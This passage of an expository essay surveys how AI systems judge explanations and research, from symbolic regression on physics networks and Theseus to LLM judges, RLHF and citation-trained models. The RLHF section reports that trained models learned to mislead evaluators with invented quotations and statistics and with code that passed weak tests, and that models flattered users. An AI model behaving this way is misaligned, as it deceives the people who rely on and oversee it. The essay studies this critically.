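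In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used symbolic regression to find out what neural networks had learned about physics. They trained networks to predict the next state of simulated gases and stars, then fixed the networks' weights. They trained a *linear probe* to estimate the gas's internal energy from a weighted sum of the activity inside a network. A symbolic regression program then searched for a formula that reproduced the probe's output from quantities such as pressure and density. The researchers allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and very heavily penalized formulas with mismatched units.

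For a turbulent layer of gas, the search returned an energy of 1.48 times the pressure, close to the correct factor of 1.5. For a red supergiant star, it returned 1.45 times the pressure plus 0.42 times the density times the square of the gas's outward speed. Internò and colleagues regard the extra term as a valid correction for the motion of the gas because it has the right units. This is weak evidence, since any multiple of the term would have the same units. Physicists also normally count the energy of bulk motion separately from internal energy.

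All the networks predicted a third simulation, of a supernova, poorly. The search still returned a formula, 0.35 − 0.06/(*P* + 0.2), where *P* is now the pressure, but Internò and colleagues dismissed it as spurious. Symbolic regression always returns the formula that scores best on its objective, whether or not the data contain a law.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result with planetary orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits, as Kepler could, would also learn Newton's mechanics.

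They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and turned each into a sequence of positions. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect for solar systems that were not in its training data.

A network could predict accurately using many internal methods, so the researchers looked at how it extrapolated from a small amount of new data. Every learning system has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to extend limited data in some ways and not others. Given three points roughly in a row, for example, one system might continue with a straight line and another with a wave. According to Newton, a planet's future depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A network that had organised its learning around these quantities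 should use them to extend new data.

To test this, Vafa and colleagues created 100 small datasets whose answers were simple functions of those quantities. They *fine-tuned* (trained further) a separate copy of the network on each dataset, then compared the copies' answers for other orbits with those of an "oracle", a simple model that received the Newtonian quantities directly. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly identical states.

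They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂/*r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, and *r* is the distance between them. The predicted forces for our own solar system were poor. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression on its predictions. One sample of systems gave

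*F* ∝ [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂)

Four other samples gave four other formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), in which the force depends only on the planet's mass. Three of the five formulas left out distance. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law every time.

The odd formulas are better evidence that the network's force predictions followed no single simple law than that the network was using those formulas. As in the supernova simulation, a search has to return some formula, and one that permits sines and cosines can nest them to fit irregular data. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network behaved as if it had a collection of rules of thumb for different tasks.

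The researchers found a similar pattern in Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid. Networks trained to predict the next move almost always chose legal ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board that still had the same legal moves as the real one. Training had rewarded legal moves, and a network can predict those without tracking every disc.

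### Objections to the orbit test

Internò and colleagues argue that fine-tuning damaged what the network had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment, froze the trained network and fitted a linear probe to predict the force. Across 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, where 1 would be perfect. After full fine-tuning, the network's own predictions had a correlation of 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance but left its record of mass intact. Symbolic regression on the probe's output produced a formula containing Newton's 1/*r*² plus a leftover term.

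This shows that the network contained information about the force, but not that it used that information to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues had already noted that a probe may read several quantities from a network without showing which of them the network relies on. The recovered formula also only partly matches Newton's, which multiplies 1/*r*² by the two masses and has no leftover term.

Internò and colleagues partly blame the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass, so the network could do well without keeping track of everything it had learned. This criticism fits the experiment on our solar system, which has only one star, but fits the strange force laws less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they obtained those from simulated systems whose stars varied in mass.

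The two groups also measured different things. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know what the network would build on when it learned a new task, so their test included training it further. If a short period of further training erases a record of distance, the record is a poor basis for new physics, even if a probe could read it beforehand.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the problem to how the original network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own arbitrary code, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals were as unrelated as distant ones. The network had to learn from examples which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. A network that can't locate two bodies accurately can't calculate the distance between them or the force, which depends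 on that distance.

Liu and colleagues gave their networks ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Their networks predicted orbits well, but still did not use Newton's approach when given a long series of past positions. With 100 positions, a probe could read the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less accurately. These networks seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, which is closer to Kepler's approach.

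The researchers then cut the input to two positions. Over a short time step, Newton's laws give

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star. Two points are too few to fit an ellipse, so the network had to compute the bend. The force became almost perfectly readable, and the shape of the ellipse became less readable.

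The networks with longer histories made more accurate long-range predictions, so someone choosing between the two designs by predictive accuracy alone would have picked the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues arrived at the Newtonian one because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two positions. They had also simplified the problem by giving the star the same mass in every simulation. If the mass had varied, two positions would not have been enough to predict the third, and a network trained on stars of a single mass cannot learn how gravity depends on mass.

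All three groups also knew which law they were looking for. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their test needs a specified theory to compare the network with, and Liu and colleagues say the same about probes. Neither method would detect a correct theory that nobody had thought to test for.

Even a clean rediscovery might not interest astronomers much. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) argue that papers about rediscovering Newton's laws treat astronomy as if it were still eighteenth-century natural philosophy. Physicists already know the forces that shape galaxies, for example, but still have to work out how those forces produced the observed galaxies. Ting and colleagues draw on Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have clear goals and methods, and ill-structured ones, which somebody must first formulate. People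 had already structured Kepler's problem before they gave it to BACON, which Simon helped create.

### Theseus and understanding

The physicist Mario Krenn had a different problem, which was understanding what his programs found. The programs designed experiments with photons, the particles of light, and some of the designs did what no physicist had managed to do, but it usually took weeks to work out why a design succeeded. Krenn and Champion (2026) recall in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* that around 2019 Krenn's group wanted its programs to produce more understanding, but could not say consistently what understanding was.

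They found an answer in the work of the philosopher Henk de Regt. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it, and a theory is intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences "without performing exact calculations". For example, an engineer meets this standard if they can see that a bridge will sag in the middle before working out by how much.

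Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the resulting program, Theseus, in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*. It represents an experiment as a graph of dots and lines. Each dot is a path a photon can take to a detector, and each line is a source that may emit a pair of photons, one along each of the two paths it connects. The line's colour gives the photons' value, such as 0 or 1, and a number called its weight determines how much the line contributes.

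A physicist might want four photons in a *GHZ state*, in which measurements find either all four with the value 0 or all four with the value 1. The experiment counts only runs in which each detector receives exactly one photon. On the graph, these correspond to sets of lines that touch every dot exactly once. A suitable graph is a square with a dot at each corner, with one pair of opposite sides coloured blue for 0 and the other pair red for 1. The two blue sides touch every corner once, and so do the two red ones. A blue side and a red side always meet at a corner, which would send two photons to one detector and none to another, so mixed results never count.

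Anyone who follows this can see that a hexagon with alternating colours would do the same for six photons. They have extended the idea to a new case without calculating anything, as de Regt's criterion requires.

Theseus starts with every possible line, which for this problem means 24, and adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

*L* = (1 − *F*) + α × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

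*F* is the *fidelity*, which measures how closely the state produced by the experiment matches the desired one and equals 1 for a perfect match. The second term pushes unnecessary weights towards zero, and the user sets α. If the fidelity exceeds 0.95 and the weights are small enough, Theseus removes a line and optimises the smaller graph. It keeps removing lines until it can no longer find a good enough solution. In this example, it ends with the four sides of the square.

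This pruning is practical only because each optimisation is fast. On a standard set of 81 entangled states, Theseus found designs for 76 within two hours, whereas an earlier program found 51 in 150 hours of processor time.

One of its new results was a six-photon state with three possible values instead of two. Earlier work had shown that this kind of equipment could not produce the state perfectly, because an unwanted combination always appears. In Theseus's design, the three wanted combinations each have strength ω and the unwanted one has strength ω³. The fidelity is therefore

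*F* = 3ω²/(3ω² + ω⁶) = 1/(1 + ω⁴/3)

When ω is 1, the fidelity is 0.75. Halving ω raises the fidelity to about 0.98, but the desired result then occurs a quarter as often. Krenn and colleagues could see how the design worked and extended it to more photons and more values without running the program again.

### How much of the standard reached the program?

The formula for *L* has no term for understanding. Krenn and Champion say that the most powerful part of de Regt's definition, about avoiding exact calculation, also makes it hard to apply directly to an algorithm. As a proxy, they chose a representation that physicists can read and had the program make each graph as small as it could. The program measured fidelity and size, while people judged whether they understood the result.

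The proxy resembles "hard to vary" because, once pruning has gone as far as it can, removing any remaining line from the graph should spoil the result.

The evidence that smaller graphs produce understanding comes mainly from the builders of Theseus, who report that they understood its solutions almost at once. They were already experts in both the graphs and the physics. A stronger test would be to give pruned and unpruned designs to other physicists and ask them to predict what happens in a new case. The group found the method useful enough to continue with it, and *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) presents an open-source program for designing a wider range of experiments.

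Krenn and two other physicists used AI to design detectors for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. The search found more than a dozen designs that should in theory be more sensitive than those of human experts. After six months of analysis, the physicists could confirm by calculation that the designs worked, but they still could not explain the main idea behind them.

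Krenn and Champion propose a field called the *philosophy of autonomous science*, which would turn aims such as understanding, curiosity, surprise and novelty into objectives that a computer can calculate and that do not depend on human psychology. Theseus only partly fits, because its graphs are small and visual to help people read them. Krenn and Champion also mention a test in which a machine shows its understanding of a subject by teaching it, but such a test is too slow to run at scale.

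The choice of proxy can matter a great deal, as two measures of surprise show. *Shannon surprisal* measures how improbable an observation was, while *Bayesian surprise* measures how much it changes a set of beliefs. If someone is certain that a coin is fair, any particular sequence of 20 tosses has a probability of about one in a million. Its surprisal is high, at 20 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is zero because the person's beliefs about the coin do not change. A machine that sought out surprisal could therefore keep collecting random results, such as coin tosses, that do not change its beliefs.

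Nobody has a convincing proxy for other aims, such as finding interesting ideas. Krenn's group asked more than 100 heads of research groups to rate how interesting they found research ideas written by AI. The group now has over 4,000 ratings but still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting.

### What the objectives selected

| System | What its objective rewarded | What people supplied | What the objective left out |
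|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | A constant combination of measurements | Variables, rules and tolerance | Causes |
| Symbolic regression | Small errors and short formulas | Variables, operations and the price of length | Whether the data contain a law |
| Orbit network | Accurate predictions of the next position | Simulated orbits and the form of the input | Which method produced the predictions |
| Theseus | High fidelity and few lines | The desired state, the graphs and the thresholds | Whether anyone understands the design |

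The choice between Kepler's account of the planets and Newton's depends mainly on scope. Both describe the orbits well, but Newton's also covers falling stones, the tides and the moons of Jupiter. If a program receives only planetary positions, its objective doesn't reward this wider scope, because it doesn't test the program on stones or tides. Vafa and colleagues had to add a test of scope after training, by asking the network for forces as well as positions. A designer could include such tests in the objective, but would first have to decide which other phenomena a theory of the planets ought to explain.

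## Language models as judges of explanations

People usually explain things in sentences, which none of the programs described so far could judge directly. ECHO needs a person to divide an argument into hypotheses first, while BACON and Theseus work with numbers and graphs. A *language model*, a neural network that learns to predict text, can take an explanation in its author's own words. The two main ways to make one judge explanations are to have it score them on named standards, or to train it on what people approve of without naming the standards.

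### Four standards and a set of weights

In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) introduced IBE-Eval, a system that judges explanations by explicit standards. They tested it on everyday questions with two possible answers. For example, did a balloon expand because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it? A language model explained, in a chain of if–then steps, how each answer could be right, and IBE-Eval picked the answer with the better explanation.

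It took four kinds of measurement:

- *Consistency*: GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, translates the steps into a logical programming language. A solver then tries to derive the conclusion from them. The explanation scores 1 if the solver succeeds and 0 if it fails.
- *Simplicity*: the system counts the rules in the solver's proof, and the nouns in the explanation that do not appear in the question or the answer.
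- *Coherence*: another network estimates how strongly the "if" part of each step supports the "then" part, and the system averages the results.
- *Uncertainty*: a network that has learned from people's ratings of scientific sentences estimates how much the explanation hedges, with words such as "might" and "probably".

One explanation of why the balloon expanded was that blowing into a balloon can inflate it, and inflating it can make it expand. The solver has to apply both rules to derive the expansion from the blowing.

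Dalal and colleagues fitted a linear regression to a small set of questions with known answers to find the weights that best predicted the correct answer. IBE-Eval therefore learned its weights from examples, as McMullin said scientists do, but the examples were labelled by which answer was right rather than by which explanation was good.

The researchers ran six tests, using explanations from three language models on each of two sets of questions. The table gives the average accuracy across the six. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

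| Measurement | Used alone | Combined with those above it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 53% | 53% |
| Rules in the proof | 60% | 60% |
| New nouns | 61% | 67% |
| Coherence | 60% | 71% |
| Uncertainty | 62% | 73% |

The full IBE-Eval system scored between 70 and 77 per cent on the six tests. When the researchers simply asked GPT-3.5 which explanation was more plausible, it averaged 54 per cent and fell below 50 on two of the tests. IBE-Eval's choices also matched human choices more closely than GPT-3.5's did, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.31 respectively. The human judges picked the right explanation more than 90 per cent of the time, but they had helped write the paper. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so its poor result is weak evidence of how a current model would do.

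Consistency hardly helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, because the language models produced valid derivations for both about equally often. Anyone who can add assumptions freely can derive almost any conclusion. Simplicity worked better because explanations of wrong answers needed more assumptions, with 6 per cent more rules and 10 per cent more new nouns on average.

Uncertainty was the best single measurement, but it is also the easiest to game. It worked because the models' explanations contained more hedging when the answer was weak, so it partly measures the writer's confidence. The salesman in Leake's example, who blamed a breakdown on expensive petrol, would have scored well on it. IBE-Eval also doesn't check facts. Dalal and colleagues found that a false explanation could pass the consistency test. They expected unification and "hard to vary" to be more difficult to measure.

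### Do models favour their own explanations?

In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?* (2025), Liu and Chu asked six language models to explain why particular scenarios showed social bias, such as a stereotype about women. They then asked each model whether it agreed with the explanations, including its own. For each judge, they ranked the six models by how often the judge agreed with their explanations.

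A model might rank its own explanations first simply because they are the best. Liu and Chu therefore compared each model's ranking of its own explanations with the average ranking from the other five. If a model ranks its explanations first and the others rank them fourth on average, quality alone does not account for the difference. Each of the six models ranked its own explanations higher than the others did, and the gap was largest for DeepSeek-R1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

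A model may prefer its own explanations because they match how it interprets the scenario, and it will probably interpret the scenario the same way when it judges as when it writes. Liu and Chu's comparison cannot separate this effect from a preference for familiar wording. Either would be a problem for a designer who uses one model both to write and to select explanations, because its selections would tend to repeat the mistakes it made in writing.

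The choice of judge affected agreement more than the choice of writer. On average, the judges' rates of agreement with the six models' explanations did not differ significantly from one writer to another, but GPT-3.5 agreed significantly less often than the other judges did. A score from a single judge therefore depends partly on which judge gave it.

There is some evidence that the judges respond to more than surface features. Liu and Chu trained small models to copy GPT-4o's explanations. Two sizes of one model, OPT, scored 91 and 92 out of 100 on an automatic measure of textual similarity, but judges agreed with only 49 per cent of the smaller one's explanations and about 75 per cent of the larger one's. Liu and Chu think the smaller models had learned the look of an explanation without its logical depth.

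*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more favourable view of such judges. The researchers had language models explain the behaviour of simulated agents, including a rescue team in which an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. In some cases they gave the explaining model a *decision path*, a short list of the checks that led to the agent's action, which they took from a simple model of the agent. In others they gave it only examples of what the agent had done, or neither.

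GPT-4o ranked the explanations on criteria such as correctness and informativeness, and in most comparisons it put those with decision paths first. An expert who checked a sample of the rescue explanations by hand mostly agreed. The hardest cases were moments when an exploring engineer behaved just like one clearing rubble. When the engineer was exploring, explanations with decision paths identified its strategy 90 per cent of the time. The others never did, because they were based on the assumption that a member of a rescue team would put rescue first.

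This agreement holds for averages over many cases, and the differences were large, so it does not show that GPT-4o can reliably choose between two good explanations of a single event. A judge might also make the same mistaken assumption as the explaining model, and approve a wrong explanation because it describes what a rescue team would normally do.

### Scoring explanations of neurons

Judges don't have to decide whether an explanation is plausible if they can test what it predicts. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea to explain individual neurons in a language model, since there are far too many for people to study one by one. One language model receives passages of text marked with the neuron's activity on each word, and writes a short explanation. A second model receives the explanation but not the activity, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each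 word. The score measures how closely the predictions follow the real activity.

Suppose that a neuron responds to five words as follows, and that there are two candidate explanations:

| Word | Real activity | Predicted from "winter weather" | Predicted from "snow, frost and sledges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| frost | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| sledge | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| beach | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lamp | 1 | 0 | 0 |

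The correlation with the real activity is 0.85 for "winter weather" and 0.98 for the list. The list scores higher although it only repeats the words that made the neuron active. It might score worse on new passages with words it lacks, such as "blizzard", so a careful researcher would calculate the score on text that the explaining model had not seen.

Even then, the score covers only part of what people want from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Explanatory Virtues Framework combines Kuhn's standards, the Bayesian ones and Deutsch's "hard to vary" with a fourth account, in which a good explanation appeals to general laws. "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is such a law, while "Every member of this school board is bald" would be true only by coincidence.

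Ayonrinde and Jaburi applied the framework to four ways of explaining neural networks and concluded that researchers often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Their criticism also applies to the neuron score, though they did not aim it at that method in particular. Predicting a neuron's activity on familiar text measures accuracy, and predicting it on new text measures what they call fruitfulness. Because the method scores each neuron separately, an explanation gets no higher score for accounting for many neurons at once. An explanation of a neuron that responds reliably to winter words could also score well even if the neuron has no effect on what the network writes.

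Ayonrinde and Jaburi found a similar weakness in *sparse autoencoders*, which describe a network's activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Some features have little effect on the network's output, so researchers could change them without making the explanation worse. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare cataloguing features to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the beetles evolved or interact.

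Researchers had usually measured simplicity by counting the features active at one time. Measuring description length instead reduced the needless splitting of one feature into several and gave researchers a principled way to choose the dictionary's size.

The most promising method that Ayonrinde and Jaburi examined is *compact proofs*. A researcher turns an explanation of a network into a proof that the network will achieve at least a certain accuracy. A good explanation gives a guarantee close to the network's real accuracy, through a proof that takes little computation. The method therefore tests accuracy and simplicity together. An explanation that misses the mechanism will usually give a useless guarantee. But nobody yet knows how to make the method work for much larger networks. Tighter guarantees also take more computation, so somebody still has to decide how much more to accept.

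### Training on approval

The alternative to naming standards is to collect people's verdicts. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, people first rate or compare a language model's answers. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The reward model judges explanations, but nobody specifies simplicity or scope as a standard. It learns to score answers by whatever features went with high ratings.

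*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes earlier research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training models on these preferences sometimes made them agree with users at the expense of the truth.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a small version of the language model Llama 2 had to choose between two possible answers to a question about a long story and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on such arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models.

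In the other task, a model wrote computer programs. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The students had ten minutes for each program. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew whether an answer came from before or after the training.

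| | Story questions, reward from verdicts on arguments | Story questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. In the first case, the readers did worse than chance. They used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so neither group had become careless.

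The training changed how the models defended their errors. Before it, an argument might begin by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other, which revealed the mistake. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more persuasive. The models' programs became harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test a student wrote. Although the arguments were more consistent, the answers were no more accurate, much as consistent explanations in IBE-Eval were no more likely to be right. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the resulting models misled people far less often.

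### A flaw in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later examined the code and found a simpler reason why the models had not learned to answer correctly. The stories averaged about 5,000 *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, but during training Llama 2 received only the first few hundred. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories and estimated that about 87 per cent lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

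The language model had no information to base its answers on, so it guessed. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time and made up evidence to support it.

They then switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and gave both networks the full stories. They also made some smaller changes. Training with ordinary human preferences now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

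Wen's team said the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators do not have time to check long texts either. The point about evaluators is fair, but the 2024 paper did not mention the restriction and presented the training as standard practice. A company that wanted correct answers would be very unlikely to hide the stories from both networks.

The correction also has limits, because Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three cases, the one with the Chatbot Arena reward, and ran no new study with human evaluators. In the case involving programs, they found that the training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not test how much this mattered. They also accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o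 in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

The figures in the table are therefore good evidence that people can do worse than chance when they have three minutes to judge a persuasive argument, but poor evidence of how often normal training produces such arguments. Other evidence suggests the problem is not confined to this experiment. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF and found that the share of answers with the top rating rose to more than 80 per cent. On political questions, weasel words also became about 10 per cent more common and empty rhetoric about 6 per cent. More vague language would make it harder to use hedging as a sign of a weak explanation, as IBE-Eval does.

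### Explanations that people like

Reward models learn from ratings, so it matters which qualities people rate highly in an explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured both how much people liked an explanation and how much it helped them.

The researchers showed 29 participants part of a rescue and asked them to predict an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one. The odds of a correct prediction were about 14 times as high with explanations made from decision paths as with those made from examples of past behaviour. But when participants directly compared how helpful the two kinds were, they showed no significant preference.

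In interviews, some participants said they knew that an explanation made from examples did not match the agent's strategy, but they liked it at least as much as the accurate one. They reasoned that it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy. Deutsch found a similar fault in the Persephone myth, but the participants treated it as a reason to judge the explanation generously.

They also could not reliably spot invented details. The researchers asked them to mark anything false or illogical and found no significant link between the details they marked and the ones that were actually false.

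The participants were university students, and Zhang and colleagues measured preference with a single question and do not say how many participants gave this reason for their choice. Still, these comparisons would have given a reward model little training signal to favour the explanations that helped people predict, while the participants' predictions would have given it a strong one. People's behaviour after reading an explanation can therefore be a better guide than their opinion of it, at least when the explanation is supposed to help them predict something.

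### Applying, weighing or imitating

IBE-Eval *applies* standards in a straightforward sense, since anyone can see that one explanation needed three rules and another five. It also *weighs* the standards, using fixed weights that suit one kind of question. It has no means of checking whether those weights would suit a dispute in astronomy, where a better theory may well introduce new nouns.

A reward model is trained to imitate people's verdicts, but it can still apply standards in doing so. People often approve of an answer because it is correct, so a model that predicts their approval may have to check answers against the evidence. The experiment with full stories supports this, since training on ordinary preferences produced many more correct answers. Without a story to check answers against, the same kind of training could reward only how an argument sounds.

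A language model is harder to classify when someone asks it only for a verdict. "The second explanation is better" could result from any of the three. Asking the model for its reasons would not show which one, because the models that Dalal and colleagues tested could produce a valid derivation for almost any answer.

Researchers could test whether a model judges explanations by their simplicity by changing one thing at a time. In one version of an explanation, they could add a detail that explains nothing, such as a god who watches the Earth tilt but does nothing. In another, they could change only the tone, by replacing "might cause" with "causes". A model that values simplicity should rate the first version lower than the original and the second the same. A model that has learned to copy ratings may instead overlook the god and rate the more confident version higher, if confident answers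 tended to get high ratings.

Testing whether a language model can weigh accuracy against simplicity requires a series of pairs in which one explanation gradually becomes more accurate and less simple than its rival. At some point the model should change which explanation it prefers. If that point stays about the same when the explanations are reworded, the model has something like a stable weighting. The point should also move in the right direction when a user asks for simplicity to count twice as much.

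The best way to detect whether a model is only imitating human judgements is to test it where people predictably go wrong, such as on a false argument containing an invented quotation. Hurried readers accept many of these arguments. If a model has learned only from such readers but rejects the argument after comparing it with the story, it must be doing more than repeating their judgements. The researchers would have to give the model the whole story and have a different model rewrite the argument first, so that the model being tested is not just recognising its own work.

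## Models trained on citations and peer review to judge research

Reward models usually learn from people who compare answers for a few minutes each. Scientists leave a much larger record of judgements when they cite some papers, ignore others and score each other's submissions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used this record to train one language model to judge research and another to propose it.

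A research idea is harder to judge than a finished explanation, because most of the evidence for it does not exist yet. Tong and colleagues define *scientific taste* as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential long-term impact. They measure a paper's impact by its expected total citations over the years.

### Training the Scientific Judge

The researchers started with 2.1 million papers posted to an online archive by the end of 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date, and kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30 per cent of its own total. A paper with 100 citations could be paired with one that had 60, but not with one that had 80. This produced 720,341 pairs, 83 per cent of them in physics.

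The model they trained, called Scientific Judge, reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers. It writes out some reasoning and then names the paper that it expects to have more citations. During training it makes eight attempts at each pair, and each attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training procedure compares each attempt with the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

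If six of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.58, and each wrong one has −1.73. Training makes the reasoning in correct attempts more likely and the reasoning in wrong ones less likely. Tong and colleagues supplied the pairs and the labels, but no list of standards such as novelty or scope.

### How accurate is it?

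The main test used 1,000 new pairs with wider citation gaps. In each pair, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and at least 32 more. The model saw each pair twice, with the order swapped, and scored a point only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and always choosing the first paper would score zero.

The larger of the two main versions has 30 billion parameters, and its results were as follows.

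| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |

The smaller version, with 4 billion parameters, rose from 58.1 to 77.3 per cent on the main test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 per cent without this training. It judged 11 fewer pairs correctly than the larger Judge, but scored higher on computer science, with 87.5 per cent against 83.5. Ordinary training can therefore give a general language model much of the ability to predict citations.

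The test on papers from 2025 matters because a model may have learned which older papers became famous. When the Judge compared two physics papers from 2015, its reasoning included the fact that thousands of later papers had cited the method in one of them, which nobody could have known in 2015. But accuracy hardly changed on papers from after the training period. On papers published between September and December 2025, after the release of the base model that Tong and colleagues used, training still raised the score from 69.6 to 81.4 per cent.

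Training transferred less well to other fields. Training a version only on computer science raised its accuracy on physics from 64.4 to 70.9 per cent, compared with 81.2 per cent after training on all fields.

The most impressive-looking result, on peer review, came from an easy test. It used submissions to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept only the top and bottom tenth of each year's papers by rating. The median rating gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One pair matched a paper that every reviewer had rated 10 with one that every reviewer had rated 0. Tong and colleagues had also removed the papers on which reviewers disagreed most, where taste would matter most.

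### What citations reward

Citation counts reflect fruitfulness better than they reflect the other standards Kuhn listed, since later work usually cites the papers it builds on. They also depend on fashion, the size of the field and the authors' fame. Matching papers by subfield and date removes some of the effect of size, but a subfield can contain both crowded and neglected topics.

The Judge's written reasoning often mentions these influences. The Judge correctly predicted that a report on Google's Gemini 2.5 would get more citations than a paper about a tool for extracting information from documents, and one of its reasons was "brand power". In another pair, it chose a report on a popular language model over a paper with machine-checked proofs. Tong and colleagues praise this choice for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". The choice correctly predicted citations, but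 a mathematician asked which paper had better established its claims might have chosen the other.

The Judge's written reasoning may not show what determined its answer, so Tong and colleagues also controlled for fame and topic. They built 541 pairs of papers linked to the same computer scientist and another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points. The Judge must have learned more than which authors are famous and which topics are popular. It may also have learned to recognise papers that other researchers will find useful. In one example, it predicted that a software library for three-dimensional data would be cited more than a new algorithm, because everyone who uses a library tends to cite it.

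Usefulness is a merit, but a widely used result can still be wrong, and a good one can go unnoticed. Gregor Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A model that accurately predicted citations over the following 30 years would have ranked his paper low. Tong and colleagues accept that citations miss work with a delayed effect and suggest modelling how citations change over time.

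Predicting which paper a research community will favor usually gives the same answer as judging which is better, so ordinary test pairs cannot show which of the two a model is doing. Researchers could collect pairs in which a heavily cited finding later failed to replicate and a less cited one held up. A model that predicts citations well should choose the heavily cited paper, which is the choice the Judge's training rewards, while a model that judges worth well should choose the paper whose finding held up.

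### Training a model to propose ideas

Tong and colleagues next used the smaller Judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker. Given a paper's title and abstract, the Thinker writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It produces eight ideas for each paper, and the Judge compares all 28 possible pairs. An idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so an idea with five wins gets 5/7, or about 0.71. Comparing ideas avoids the need to score each one on its own.

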